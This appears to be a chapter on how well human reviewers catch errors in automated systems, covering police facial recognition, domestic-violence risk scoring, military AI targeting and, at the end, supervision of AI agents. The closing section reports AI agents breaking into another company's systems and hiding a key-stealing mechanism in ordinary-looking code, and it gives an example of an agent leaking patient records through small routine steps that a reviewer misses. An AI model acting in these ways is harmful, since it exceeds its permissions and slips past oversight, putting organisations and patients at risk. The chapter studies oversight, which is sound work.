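### The London trials of 2018 and 2019

For *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*, Fussey and Murray (2019) observed the last six of the Met's ten trial deployments, in Stratford, Soho and Romford. The threshold then was 0.55, the manufacturer's recommended setting. Operators were supposed to decide "on the balance of probability" whether a match was credible and, if so, radio a description to nearby officers.

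The software produced 42 alerts that officers could act on. They rejected 16 and accepted 26. Four of the 26 people disappeared into the crowd, and officers stopped the other 22. Identity checks showed that the software had matched 8 of them correctly and 14 incorrectly.

The operators accepted the first seven alerts they could act on, and six of those turned out to be wrong. An operator first rejected an alert midway through the third deployment, after noticing that the watchlist picture showed a much older woman. Operators rejected alerts more often after that, which suggests that they learned something from practice and visible mistakes that they had not learned from the briefings. Officers at two early briefings had heard that human judgment was critical, but also that the technology was "very accurate" or "100% effective" at spotting people on the list.

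These figures don't show what share of the wrong matches the officers caught, because nobody checked the identity of the people whose matches they rejected. If all 16 rejected matches were wrong, the officers caught 16 of 30 known errors, or 53%, but two cases show that rejections could be mistaken. In Soho, one operator was concluding that a match was wrong because of an age difference, but his colleague had already left the van and stopped the man, who was wanted. In Romford, the control room dismissed an alert, but officers on the street stopped the person anyway and made an arrest.

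Fussey and Murray describe a "presumption to intervene". In Romford, when people in the van disagreed, the approach was to stop the person. Operators sometimes radioed a description while still deliberating, to gain time, and each time this led to an attempted stop. In Stratford, officers stood so close to the cameras that the matched person reached them within seconds. Moving the officers further away would have given the operator more time but made it easier to lose people.

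Handheld devices, meant as a second check, made this worse. They received each alert at the same time as the control room and also showed possible matches below the 0.55 threshold. In the last deployment, street officers decided to stop someone at least five times, often while the control room was still deliberating. Two of the five matches were correct. Acting on one of the three wrong matches, five plain-clothes officers surrounded a 14-year-old schoolboy and led him by the wrists into a side street. The control room later judged that match not credible. Officers with handhelds frequently overruled decisions not to stop someone, but never overruled a decision to make a stop.

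Boredom may have mattered as well. One Stratford deployment produced a single alert in ten hours. Officers acted on it, and it was wrong.

### The Met's figures for 2025 and 2026

The recent figures are much better. BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that the Met made 962 arrests after live deployments between September 2024 and September 2025 and recorded ten false alerts, none of which led to an arrest. Reuters reports that more than 3 million faces were scanned. Other counts of false alerts differ, partly because they cover different periods. A London Assembly motion mentions 12 in the calendar year 2025, while Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* gives eight.

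The rows of the Met's log for 6 January to 16 October 2026 add up to 2,878 alerts in 295 deployments. The Met confirmed 17 of the alerts as false, about one in 170. The log has errors, such as a Catford row in which the true and false alerts add up to more than the total. The Met also counts about 50 alerts as true without having confirmed them, and about a dozen more are unexplained. Even if all of these were false, fewer than 3% of alerts would have been wrong, whereas most of the alerts that officers checked in 2018 and 2019 were wrong.

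A "true" alert means that the software identified the right person, not that officers had grounds to arrest them. Just over half of the alerts in 2026 led to an arrest, because the watchlist also includes people under court orders whom officers may only want to check. This is why the Met can report very few errors while Big Brother Watch's *The Met Police’s use of live facial recognition branded “chilling” by campaigners* objects that most people flagged in the previous year's report were not wanted for arrest.

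The police argue that they have cut errors by raising the threshold and using trained people to check every alert. The threshold was 0.64 in every deployment in the 2026 log. After the High Court ruled in its favour in April 2026, the Metropolitan Police stated in *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* that "technology never replaces professional judgement".

Fussey and Murray list the score of every alert in Soho and Romford, and every match that an identity check proved wrong had scored 0.60 or less. A threshold of 0.64 would have prevented all nine of those wrongful stops without any help from an operator, but it would also have missed five of the eight people whom the software correctly identified. Although the manufacturer has since improved the software, and a score of 0.64 no longer means the same thing, the trade-off remains. The log records false alerts but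 not wanted people who walked past unnoticed.

The value of the human check is harder to judge. Officers did not stop four of the ten people wrongly flagged in the year to September 2025. If a reviewer's doubts were the reason in all four cases, reviewers caught 40% of the errors, but with only ten errors the true rate could be from about 12% to 74%. The 2026 log doesn't record whether an operator, a street officer or an identity check exposed each false alert, so it doesn't help narrow that range.

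The National Physical Laboratory, a British measurement institute, independently tested the software for the police in 2023. It found about one false alert per 6,000 passers-by at a threshold of 0.6 with 10,000 people on the watchlist. That result supports the claim that the software has improved, but it does not measure how well officers review the alerts. No outside team appears to have repeated Fussey and Murray's observations inside the control room since the Met raised the threshold.

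The Met also cites the laboratory's test as evidence that the software has no statistically significant bias, but critics dispute that reading, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* (2026). A strict threshold produces so few false alerts that a small test can easily miss a difference between groups. In the year to September 2025, eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black. Ten cases can't establish the cause, which might be the software, the watchlist or the choice of neighbourhoods, but they are a good reason to run a larger test.

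The Met is now moving from vans to fixed cameras that officers monitor remotely. In a six-month pilot in Croydon, the cameras scanned 470,000 faces and led to 173 arrests, with one false alert. Computer Weekly's *Met claims success for permanent facial recognition in Croydon* reports that locating a wanted person took less than half as long as with vans. This helps officers make arrests, but if the time was saved by shortening the operator's check, it would bring back the problem in Stratford.

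### How well people compare unfamiliar faces

An operator who has time to compare two faces may still get the answer wrong. People can recognise their friends in poor photographs, and this seems to make them overestimate how well they can compare two pictures of a stranger.

In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014), White, Kemp and colleagues asked Australian passport officers to compare people standing in front of them with photographs. The officers accepted 14% of photographs that showed someone else and rejected 6% of those that showed the right person. Officers with many years of service did no better than new recruits.

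Reviewing a computer's suggestions is harder, because the software has already picked out the strangers who look most like the person in the photo. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) gave people lists of candidates from a system that screens passport applications for fraud. Students made errors on more than half of the adult faces, and passport officers who used the system every day did no better. Specialist facial examiners, who have long training and mentoring, were about 20 percentage points more accurate than both groups.

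Some people are skilled at matching faces, but they are uncommon. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (2018), Phillips and colleagues tested several groups on 20 difficult pairs of face photographs. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the median forensic examiner scored 0.93 and the median student 0.68. "Super-recognisers", people with an unusual natural talent for faces, scored much closer to the examiners than to the students. However, the examiners had up to three months and their usual tools, so their score applies to laboratory work, such as examining a photograph from a burglary, and is not evidence of how well an officer can match faces in eight seconds.

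Towler and colleagues (2019) found that professional courses in face comparison lasting an hour or half a day did not improve accuracy, although 93% of the trainees believed they had got better. A police force would probably gain more by testing its staff and assigning face comparison to those who score well than by relying on short courses.

Seeing the computer's answer first also changes how similar two faces must look before a person calls them a match. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) showed volunteers pairs of faces, some labelled with an earlier decision that they matched or didn't. The labels changed this threshold but not the volunteers' ability to tell matching pairs from non-matching ones. An alert has the same effect on an operator, since it always comes with the label "match".

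### Retrospective searches in the United States

A retrospective search starts from a picture of an unknown suspect, as in the earlier shop-theft example. Officers don't have to stop someone before they walk away, so the reviewer has days to check the result. Many American police departments tell officers to treat the result as a lead and find independent evidence before arresting anyone. The Metropolitan Police also promises in its guidance that a person will always review a match from its retrospective system.

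Officers often ignore the requirement for independent evidence. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) examined records from 23 American police departments that kept sufficiently detailed records. Fifteen of them, in 12 states, had arrested people identified by the software with no other evidence linking them to the crime, in most cases against their own policies. One police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match". In the eight wrongful arrests then publicly known, the Post found that police had skipped basic steps, such as checking alibis or comparing a suspect's appearance with the description. The 23 departments were not a random sample, and many others keep no usable records, so the share of all searches that lead to arrests without other evidence is unknown.

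Police often treat a witness's identification as corroboration of a facial recognition match, but it is much weaker evidence than it seems. When the software selects an innocent person, it does so because he looks like the man in the picture. If a detective then puts his photograph in a line-up with five people chosen less carefully for their resemblance, a witness who remembers the culprit will tend to pick him, making the same mistake as the software for the same reason. In one of the Post's cases, a detective near St Louis steered a security guard with a brain injury towards the photograph of Christopher Gatlin, who spent more than a year in jail before prosecutors dropped the case.

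Later cases follow the same pattern. In April 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams for indecent exposure after a face search and after the victim identified him. He was about eight inches taller than the man she had described, and his phone's location data showed he was miles away. In July 2025, police arrested Angela Lipps in Tennessee for bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota, after a face search in Fargo. She spent more than five months in jail before her bank records showed that she had been in Tennessee at the time of the fraud.

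In both cases, the error was exposed by evidence that had existed all along and did not depend on the suspect's face. A reviewer needs a second source of information like this, as hotline staff in Allegheny County had when they could open the original records. But in these two cases nobody looked at the evidence until the suspect was in custody, so the problem was less whether police could check it than what they required before an arrest. A prosecutor or judge could supply the missing check by refusing a warrant based only on a face match and a line-up, if the application disclosed that software had picked the suspect.

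### VioGén and the power to raise a score

Spanish police have used the VioGén system since 2007 to estimate how likely a woman who reports domestic violence is to be attacked again. An officer fills in a form of about 35 questions on topics such as weapons, threats and jealousy, and a formula assigns one of five risk levels: not appreciable, low, medium, high or extreme. The level determines how much protection the police must provide, from a phone number to constant guarding.

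Officers may raise the risk level set by the formula but not lower it. This is sensible, because underestimating the danger can lead to a death, while overestimating it mainly wastes police time. An officer must still disagree with the formula to use the override, and officers leave the level unchanged in about 95% of cases.

In 2022 the consultancy Eticas and a foundation run by survivors of domestic violence published an external audit. The Interior Ministry had not given Eticas access to the system's data, so the audit relied on public statistics, documents and interviews with 31 women. Eticas estimated that only about one in seven women who sought police protection in 2021 received it, and concluded that officers were treating the score as the decision. Many of the women had filled in the form with an officer just after an attack, when they were in shock and did not know how much depended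 on their answers. A supervisor who reads the form later cannot see what they left out.

*An Algorithm Told Police She Was Safe. Then Her Husband Killed Her.* (New York Times, 2024) describes the case of Lobna Hemid, whose risk VioGén rated as low after her husband beat her. He killed her seven weeks later. The article also cites a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom the system had assessed, 55 of whom had been rated at "not appreciable" or "low" risk. Most women in the system had one of those two ratings, so even a fairly accurate formula would place many of the victims there. The figure therefore doesn't prove that the formula is useless, but it does show that overrides did not save these women.

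The successor, VioGén 2, came into use in January 2025 and removed the level "not appreciable", so every woman with an active case now counts as being at some risk. This change protects women whether or not the officer notices a mistake. It does less for a woman at high risk whom the formula rates as low, because she still depends on an officer to disagree with the rating.

### A British visa tool

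From 2015 to 2020, the British Home Office used a "streaming tool" to rate the risk of visa applications as green, amber or red, based partly on nationality. Officials made every formal decision. Applications rated red got more scrutiny and went to more experienced staff.

The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, who audits the Home Office, examined the process in 2017. At one decision centre, officials had granted about 96% of green applications, 81% of amber ones and just under half of red ones. The inspector warned that staff might treat the colours as decisions and look for reasons to confirm them.

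The figures fit that fear, but they also fit a tool that sorts applications correctly. The Home Office could have tested this by giving officials a sample of applications with the colours hidden. If they refused far fewer of the red ones than when the colours were visible, the colours had been influencing them. The Home Office could not learn much from later outcomes, because refused applicants never had the chance to obey or break the terms of a visa. Campaigners also argued that refusals fed back into a nationality's risk rating, so that officials who followed the colours would make later ratings look more justified. The Home Office dropped the tool in August 2020, before a court could rule on the campaigners' challenge.

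### What override rates can show

An override rate is the share of outputs that reviewers reject or change. It depends on both how often the system is wrong and how well reviewers notice errors. In the earlier notation, it equals p × h + (1 − p) × f.

The same override rate can leave very different numbers of women with too little protection. In two invented scenarios, officers use a formula to assess the risk to 1,000 women and raise 50 of the scores, or 5%, about the rate reported for VioGén. In the first, the formula underrates 60 women, and officers raise 45 of those scores and 5 others, leaving 15 women with too little protection. In the second, the formula underrates 300 women, and officers raise 30 of those scores and 20 others, leaving 270 with too little protection.

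In London in 2018, operators rejected none of the first seven alerts they could act on because they believed the software too readily. In 2026, operators doing their job perfectly would also reject very few alerts, because the software is usually right. Only the identity checks make it possible to tell whether a low rejection rate comes from excessive trust or accurate software.

Override rates are still useful as a warning. A manager might ask why one officer never rejects a match while her colleagues reject one in ten, why rejections stop during night shifts, or why the rate didn't change when the developer replaced the software. The manager shouldn't set a target for rejections, because officers can meet it by rejecting good matches at random.

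Outcomes can also mislead, because the decision often changes them. If the police guard a woman whom VioGén rates as high risk and nobody attacks her, either the rating was wrong or the guard worked. If an operator rejects an alert, the person walks away and the police never learn who it was. The police could find out only by stopping people whom their reviewer had cleared, which would cause the harm that the review is meant to prevent. Tests on archived cases avoid this problem.

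## Running human review in military targeting

Staff who plan an air strike can seldom check anything in person, whereas a police officer who doubts a face match can ask the man for his papers. If the staff approve the wrong building, they may learn of it only from photographs of the ruins. They therefore have to catch errors before the strike, using records and images that other people collected.

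Fussey and Murray observed the Met's control room, but no outside researchers have published similar observations of a wartime targeting cell. Most public information comes from anonymous officials and soldiers, and from armies that dispute their accounts. The known cases are therefore much better evidence of how review can fail than of how often it fails.

### From intelligence record to strike

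A strike on a fixed site usually begins with a database entry that gives the site's coordinates and a description, such as "naval facility". Targeteers, the staff who turn intelligence into proposed strikes, select entries that serve the operation's aims. Imagery specialists study the site, lawyers advise on whether an attack would be lawful, a commander decides, and a crew launches the weapon. Soldiers call this sequence the kill chain.

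The American military now does much of this work in Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to detect objects in drone footage with AI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, the system combines more than 150 data inputs and sits between the first intelligence inputs and the later stages of review. Military Times reports that it also uses Anthropic's Claude model to rank targets and draft legal justifications for strikes. *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary citing Reuters, says that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran.

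Maven is a decision-support system because people formally choose what to attack. Therefore, rules written for autonomous weapons, such as Directive 3000.09, mostly do not cover it.

Its ability to recognise objects is modest, at least in the published figures. Pentagon data in a 2024 Bloomberg report, cited by Military Times, put its accuracy at about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. Newer versions may do better. In 2021, an experimental Air Force targeting system was about 25% accurate in real conditions but reported 90% confidence, which would have misled any analyst who relied on that score. These figures cover tasks such as telling a tank from a lorry, not judging whether a building still belongs to the navy that once used it, which was the question in Minab.

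### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. A United Nations mission counted 157, and Military Times reports at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials.

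The Pentagon has not released its inquiry. Most of what is known about the findings comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg News, and other outlets carried or summarised its reporting. Several articles that agree may therefore rely on the same few people. These officials were directly involved in the inquiry, but they chose what to disclose, and outsiders can't check their account against the documents.

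According to these officials, the error in the record was years old. The school stood on land that had belonged to a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. Commercial satellite images suggest that by 2017 the school had its own entrances and walls separating it from the base, and an image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and logged them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as a Guard facility in 2026.

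The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes the database, MIDB, as a 1980s system that depends heavily on manual entry and whose replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry. The article also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used was seven years old. If that is right, the pictures dated from about 2019, when the playground was already visible, and their age alone would not explain the mistake. Somebody either did not look closely or trusted the label more than the picture.

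The pace of the operation made such a check less likely. The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In earlier conflicts, staff had spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets, and officials said Maven condensed much of this work into several minutes. That figure covers only the preparation of the lists, so it does not show how long anyone spent reviewing the school.

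The table lists the main points at which someone might have caught the error, and what officials and the press said about each.

| Step | Who reviews | What they could have caught | What reportedly happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence record | Intelligence analysts | The change from base to school | One analyst noticed, but the note never reached the targeting database |
| Target list | Targeteers and imagery specialists, using Maven | A playground in the pictures | The site emerged as a recommended target for the first day |
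| Target vetting | Intelligence staff | Old or contradictory evidence | This step is optional, and it is unclear whether anyone began it |
| Civilian-harm review | Specialists in protecting civilians | Children at the site, or a less dangerous way to attack | Nobody from the team reviewed the site |
| Legal advice and approval | Lawyers and commanders | A target that had lost its military use | Nobody has said publicly who approved it or what they saw |
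| Launch | The missile crew | Little, because a Tomahawk crew fires from far away | Two missiles hit the school and its grounds |

This long series of checks offers less protection than it appears to, because reviewers who all read the same wrong database entry tend to miss the same error, as do two analysts at the same screen. A lawyer can correctly answer whether it is lawful to attack a Guard naval facility without knowing that the building is no longer used as one.

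Independent information about the school was easy to find. A Reuters investigation cited by Military Times found that the school had its own website and was active on social media. A reviewer assigned to look for civilians might have found these pages in a few minutes.

The Pentagon built up its teams of civilian-harm specialists after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. Their checks, which include mapping the civilians around a target, had become routine but were never mandatory. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth then cut the staff of several of these teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people. The team at Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, went from ten people to one.

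A hypothetical workload illustrates the effect of that cut. If a specialist needs 30 minutes for each site, 1,000 sites would take ten people 50 hours each, but would take one person more than 12 working weeks. Officials said the command had also decided not to involve the team in planning and operations. They could not say whether the team's checks would have raised questions about the school.

### Whether Maven was at fault

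The officials said that some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but the officials did not know why. This resembles the form of automation bias in which people miss problems that a system does not flag, except that Maven may not have had this function. A reviewer who sees no warning can conclude that the data passed a check that no person or system performed.

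A Palantir spokesperson said in the Los Angeles Times that the company is not responsible for the data fed into Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the company's contracts said that the government has primary responsibility for the quality of the data. They added that users of such tools often form expectations that differ from the contract, which suggests that a correct contract offers little protection if nobody explains it to users.

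Former military officials quoted by Semafor took a similar view to Palantir's, that "humans — not AI — are to blame", because people had kept stale data and fed it to Maven. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center and has no inside knowledge of the strike, told Military Times that it looked like an attack on supplied coordinates rather than an AI malfunction.

This view explains where the error began but doesn't rule out that Maven contributed later. Software can make a wrong entry more dangerous without changing it, by moving it towards a strike so fast that fewer people question it. But a few more hours might have changed nothing, because staff had already reviewed the building several times in slower years without correcting the entry.

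The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that the available reporting does not establish that software chose to attack a school. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Centcom, has said that humans keep the final authority over what to attack and when. David Petraeus, a retired general who once held Cooper's post but is outside the inquiry, said in October that he believed a person made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

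The UN mission assessed whether the military had met its duty to verify its targets, rather than assessing the software. It found that the United States had failed "to do everything feasible to verify" that the school was a military target, and that this went beyond negligence. It also found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. On this view, a person's approval of the target would not have been enough, because the legal test is what that person and the organisation did to check it.

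### The changes since Minab

Palantir has since built functions into Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag factors that would disqualify the target. A person familiar with the work said the functions had already caught some anomalies. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, summarising a Bloomberg report of September 2026, describes dozens of changes, including more open-source intelligence on civilian activity and stricter procedures for updating planned targets before a strike.

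Adding open sources is the most promising of these changes, because a school's website is independent of the military database. But nobody has published how many planted errors the new functions catch or how many sound targets they wrongly flag. If officers come to rely on these functions, they may give unflagged targets even less attention than before. Maven also can't correct the authoritative database, so an error it finds for one strike may still be there for the next unless a person fixes the entry.

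The inquiry was still unpublished in October. Hegseth's advisers had told staff they intended to hold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing, although officials told Bloomberg it had been nearly complete for months. Centcom held a symposium on civilian harm that month. There has been no public sign that Centcom has rebuilt its ten-person team.

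### Israel's Lavender system

The error in Minab was about a place. Human review is harder when a system marks people, because a photograph may show no sign that someone belongs to an armed group.

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham into Lavender, which he described as an AI system that rated how likely each man in Gaza was to belong to an armed group. His sources were six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war that began in October 2023. They said Lavender had at one point marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants.

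According to these officers, the army authorised wide use of the lists after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding that about 90% were correct. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving an attack, and had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Reviewers mainly checked that the target was a man, since the armed groups' fighters were men.

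That check can catch a mistake only when the person marked is a woman. It would reject a woman who had picked up a militant's old phone, but not her brother if he had picked it up instead. The officers said the system could also wrongly mark a police officer, a relative of a militant or a man who shared a militant's name, and the check would miss these men too. The review therefore caught almost none of the men who were wrongly marked.

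If 10% of 37,000 marks were wrong, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. Reviewing every name for 20 seconds would take about 206 hours. Ten minutes each would take more than 6,000 hours, which a large army could manage over some months but not in the first weeks of a war. The officers also said that commanders accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in an attack on a junior militant, so a wrong mark could lead to the deaths of a whole household.

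The Israeli army rejected this account. It said that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently and that officers assess the expected civilian harm of each strike. The army's denial that it uses AI to identify militants fits poorly with a public talk in 2023, in which an Israeli intelligence officer described using machine learning to find unknown members of Hamas, though he also said that people made the decisions.

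The two sides may disagree partly because the army is describing its rules and the officers are describing what they did. An army can require an independent examination that its officers do not carry out when they have dozens of names to approve each day. Six officers who agree on many details are stronger evidence than one, but their accounts cannot show how most reviewers behaved, and the army has not released the logs that would. The 10% error rate is also second-hand and applied to a sample from before the wartime use. A different threshold for marking someone would have changed the rate.

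### A false report about a Chinese ship

Reviewers caught an AI error in the spring of 2026, though very late. During the Iran war, the American military circulated an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in their CNN article, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, that the report was false.

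Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* relays details that four anonymous sources gave CNN. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the material on board. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

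The second use may have done as much damage as the first. A chatbot's answer invites some doubt, but officers are used to relying on reports in the official format, so the formatting removed their cue to check. If the report had labelled each claim that came from a chatbot and linked it to the manifest, a reader could have compared the two. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* adds that different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards, with no single standard for verifying the tools' output.

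Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship when officials decided to look at the report more closely. They discovered how the analyst had produced it and that the chatbot had been wrong. Who asked for the closer look, and why, is not public. The reason may have been a required check before boarding, a sceptical officer or luck, and each would have different implications for how to prevent a similar error.

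CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. One source said the report "almost started a war". The plan was to intercept and board the vessel, so this is a judgement about how China would have reacted. The case shows that a last check can catch a false report when there is still time for one, but the number that get through remains unknown because an uncaught error would look like ordinary intelligence.

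### Early use of Maven in Somalia

Supporters of AI targeting argue that it should reduce civilian deaths by making attacks more precise. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) tested that claim against the early use of Project Maven in Somalia. Maven's detection software arrived at Baledogle airbase in December 2017. Shabibi found that civilian harm increased after its introduction and found no evidence that it had reduced harm.

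The same analysis appeared in The Intercept as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. For several reasons, the figures can't show that AI caused the increase, though a reader could easily take the headline to mean that it did.

Most importantly, the rules for strikes had changed first. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities". According to The Intercept (2020), this meant that strikes there no longer required near certainty that civilians would not be injured or killed. The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter* quotes General Thomas Waldhauser, who then led American forces in Africa, as saying that the looser rules allowed faster attacks. Another of its sources said there was almost no quality control in how strikes were vetted. Either the looser rules or the poor vetting could have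 raised the number of civilian deaths without any AI.

The number of attacks was also rising. Airwars' *Civilian Casualties*, an archived article from January 2018, reported at least 161 strikes in Yemen and Somalia during Trump's first year, more than triple the number from the year before. Most of that year had passed before Maven arrived. More strikes tend to kill more civilians even if accuracy stays the same, so a fair comparison would use harm per strike.

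Even that comparison would rest on small numbers. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* lists 302 declared American actions since 2007 and 99 alleged incidents of civilian harm. Suppose that 10 of 100 strikes harmed civilians before the software arrived and 16 of 100 did afterwards. The difference of 6 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 9 points, so chance could account for it.

The best test would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, in the same months and under the same rules, but the military has kept secret which strikes the software assisted. Airwars has a good case against the claim that AI has demonstrably protected civilians, because those making the claim hold the data and have not published it. Airwars does not have evidence that AI increased harm to civilians. Even a clear result would be weak evidence about the targeting platform of 2026, because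 the software of 2017 mainly found objects in video.

A strike in Syria shows how better detection could do harm. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. Shabibi, citing Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, writes that the software detected a vehicle the human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. The attack killed two men and took off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers driving home from an olive press. The military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

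If the account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle. Someone still had to work out who was in the vehicle while a raid was under way and most of the surveillance was pointed at the compound. Detecting more objects means more decisions of this kind, so a force that adds detection without adding people or time for identification makes the reviewer's job harder.

### Approval under jamming in Ukraine

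The war in Ukraine is the largest practical test of whether people can approve individual attacks. Both sides use large numbers of small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies into the target while watching live video. Each attack therefore involves a human decision, and the pilot often sees the target until the last second.

This arrangement depends on a radio link that the enemy tries to jam, usually most successfully near the target. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated in 2025 that autonomous guidance could raise the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20% to about 70–80%. The estimate does not come from a controlled trial, but even half that gain would let an army do the same damage with far fewer drones and less exposure for its crews. Pilots have to stay within range, and their antennas and signals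 can give away their position. Russian units such as Rubicon specialise in hunting the pilots.

In the most common form of this autonomy, the pilot selects a target on the screen and the software steers the drone for the last few hundred metres, even if the link fails. The drone is then carrying out a recent human decision, as in the earlier example of the approved radar, whereas a drone that loses its link and then searches for a target is not.

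Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times said it leaves the final decision to strike to a human operator. Manufacturers have reasons to say this, and the answer may hide whether the operator approves a strike on a particular vehicle or a search for targets. Matviyuk's reasons for keeping an operator were partly practical. He said automatic targeting finds less than half of the targets because troops camouflage them, and that the operator's command keeps civilians from being hit. He also said his company is working towards using people "less and less", and that autonomy suits large offensives against targets in the open.

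Like jamming, a high ratio of drones to operators puts pressure on human review. Suppose one operator oversees ten drones, each drone finds a target within the same minute, and she needs 15 seconds to judge each picture. She can approve four attacks in that minute. The other six drones must wait, and they may lose their targets or be shot down in the meantime. The army can train more operators, accept the lost attacks or shorten the 15 seconds. Shortening the review is the easiest option, but it turns approval into a formality.

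Armies can gain some of the military advantage of autonomy while keeping human approval. Both armies fly drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which radio jamming can't affect, so the pilot keeps a clear picture until impact. The fibre adds weight, limits the range and can snag or break, and it doesn't reduce the number of pilots needed. But it shows that engineers can sometimes solve the problem of a lost link without removing the person.

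The humanitarian case for autonomy is that software could make fewer mistakes than a frightened or exhausted soldier and does not seek revenge. Events in Ukraine give this argument some support. In May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Russian forces had deliberately attacked civilians with drones in Kherson province, and that these killings were crimes against humanity. The pilots could see on live video that their targets were civilians. Human approval gave no protection there because the pilots lacked what Sterz and colleagues call a fitting intention.

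Autonomous drones would not have protected Kherson's residents from a commander who wanted to kill them, since he could have set the software to attack anything that moved. The humanitarian case against autonomy is that software which recognises vehicles can't reliably tell a surrendering soldier from a fighting one, or an aid worker's van from a supply van, and that every drone running it will make the same mistakes. No public data compare civilian harm per attack for piloted drones and for drones that complete the attack autonomously. The evidence for autonomy's military advantage is therefore stronger than the evidence that it protects civilians or that it endangers them.

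### What the failures have in common

In each of the reported targeting failures, a person formally made the decision or was about to. Another approval step would not have helped, because none of these people had enough information to judge the target. At Minab, the chain of reviewers had no independent source, and the staff cuts had removed the people most likely to look for one. The officers who described Lavender could reject a name, but they had no basis for doing so and almost no time. At Barisha, the commander had a detection but no identification.

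The Chinese ship came closest to disaster for the same reason, since officers downstream had only the finished report. The incident ended differently because, while the aircraft could still turn back, someone checked how the analyst had produced that report. Patriot crews in 2003 had about a minute and a broken source of identification, and participants in the simulated strike experiments received the advice only after the evidence had disappeared from view. Time seems to help mainly when reviewers can use it to consult information that the system did not supply.

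How much the AI contributed is much less certain. For Minab, stale data, haste, staff cuts and misplaced trust in Maven all made the same mistake more likely, and the leaked account does not establish which of them, if removed, would have saved the school. For Lavender, even what the reviewers did is disputed. The effects of the software and the looser rules can't be separated in the Somalia figures. Nobody outside the two armies knows how many drones in Ukraine now choose a target after losing contact with their pilot, or what they hit.

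## Supervising general-purpose AI agents

The analyst whose chatbot misidentified the Chinese ship's cargo still had to send out the report, but an AI agent could have done that too. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. People overseeing an agent therefore have to judge its actions as well as its writing, often while it is still working.

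### Why coding agents are dual-use

To repair a security flaw, a programmer has to find it and often has to show that someone could exploit it. An attacker needs the same skills, so a capable coding agent can help either of them without any change to the model. In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into another company's systems. OpenAI then used its models to search its own critical infrastructure for weaknesses, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

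An overseer often can't tell an action's purpose from the action alone. Anthropic sorted nearly a million actions taken by its customers' agents into groups and had its Claude model estimate the risk of each. In one of the groups rated riskiest, agents hid a way to steal access keys inside ordinary-looking software. Anthropic believes many of these actions were security tests, but it could not see enough of its customers' systems to be sure.

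### Many small actions

An officer reviewing a face match judges one output and knows what will happen if she accepts it. An agent may take hundreds of actions after a single instruction. Suppose a hospital asks an agent to find out why its appointment system is slow. The agent opens a settings file that contains a password, connects to the patient database, copies some records to run a test and sends the test files to an outside service for analysis. Each step is routine in programming, but together the steps send patients' records out of the hospital. A reviewer who sees one action at a time will notice the leak only if she remembers what was in the earlier files.

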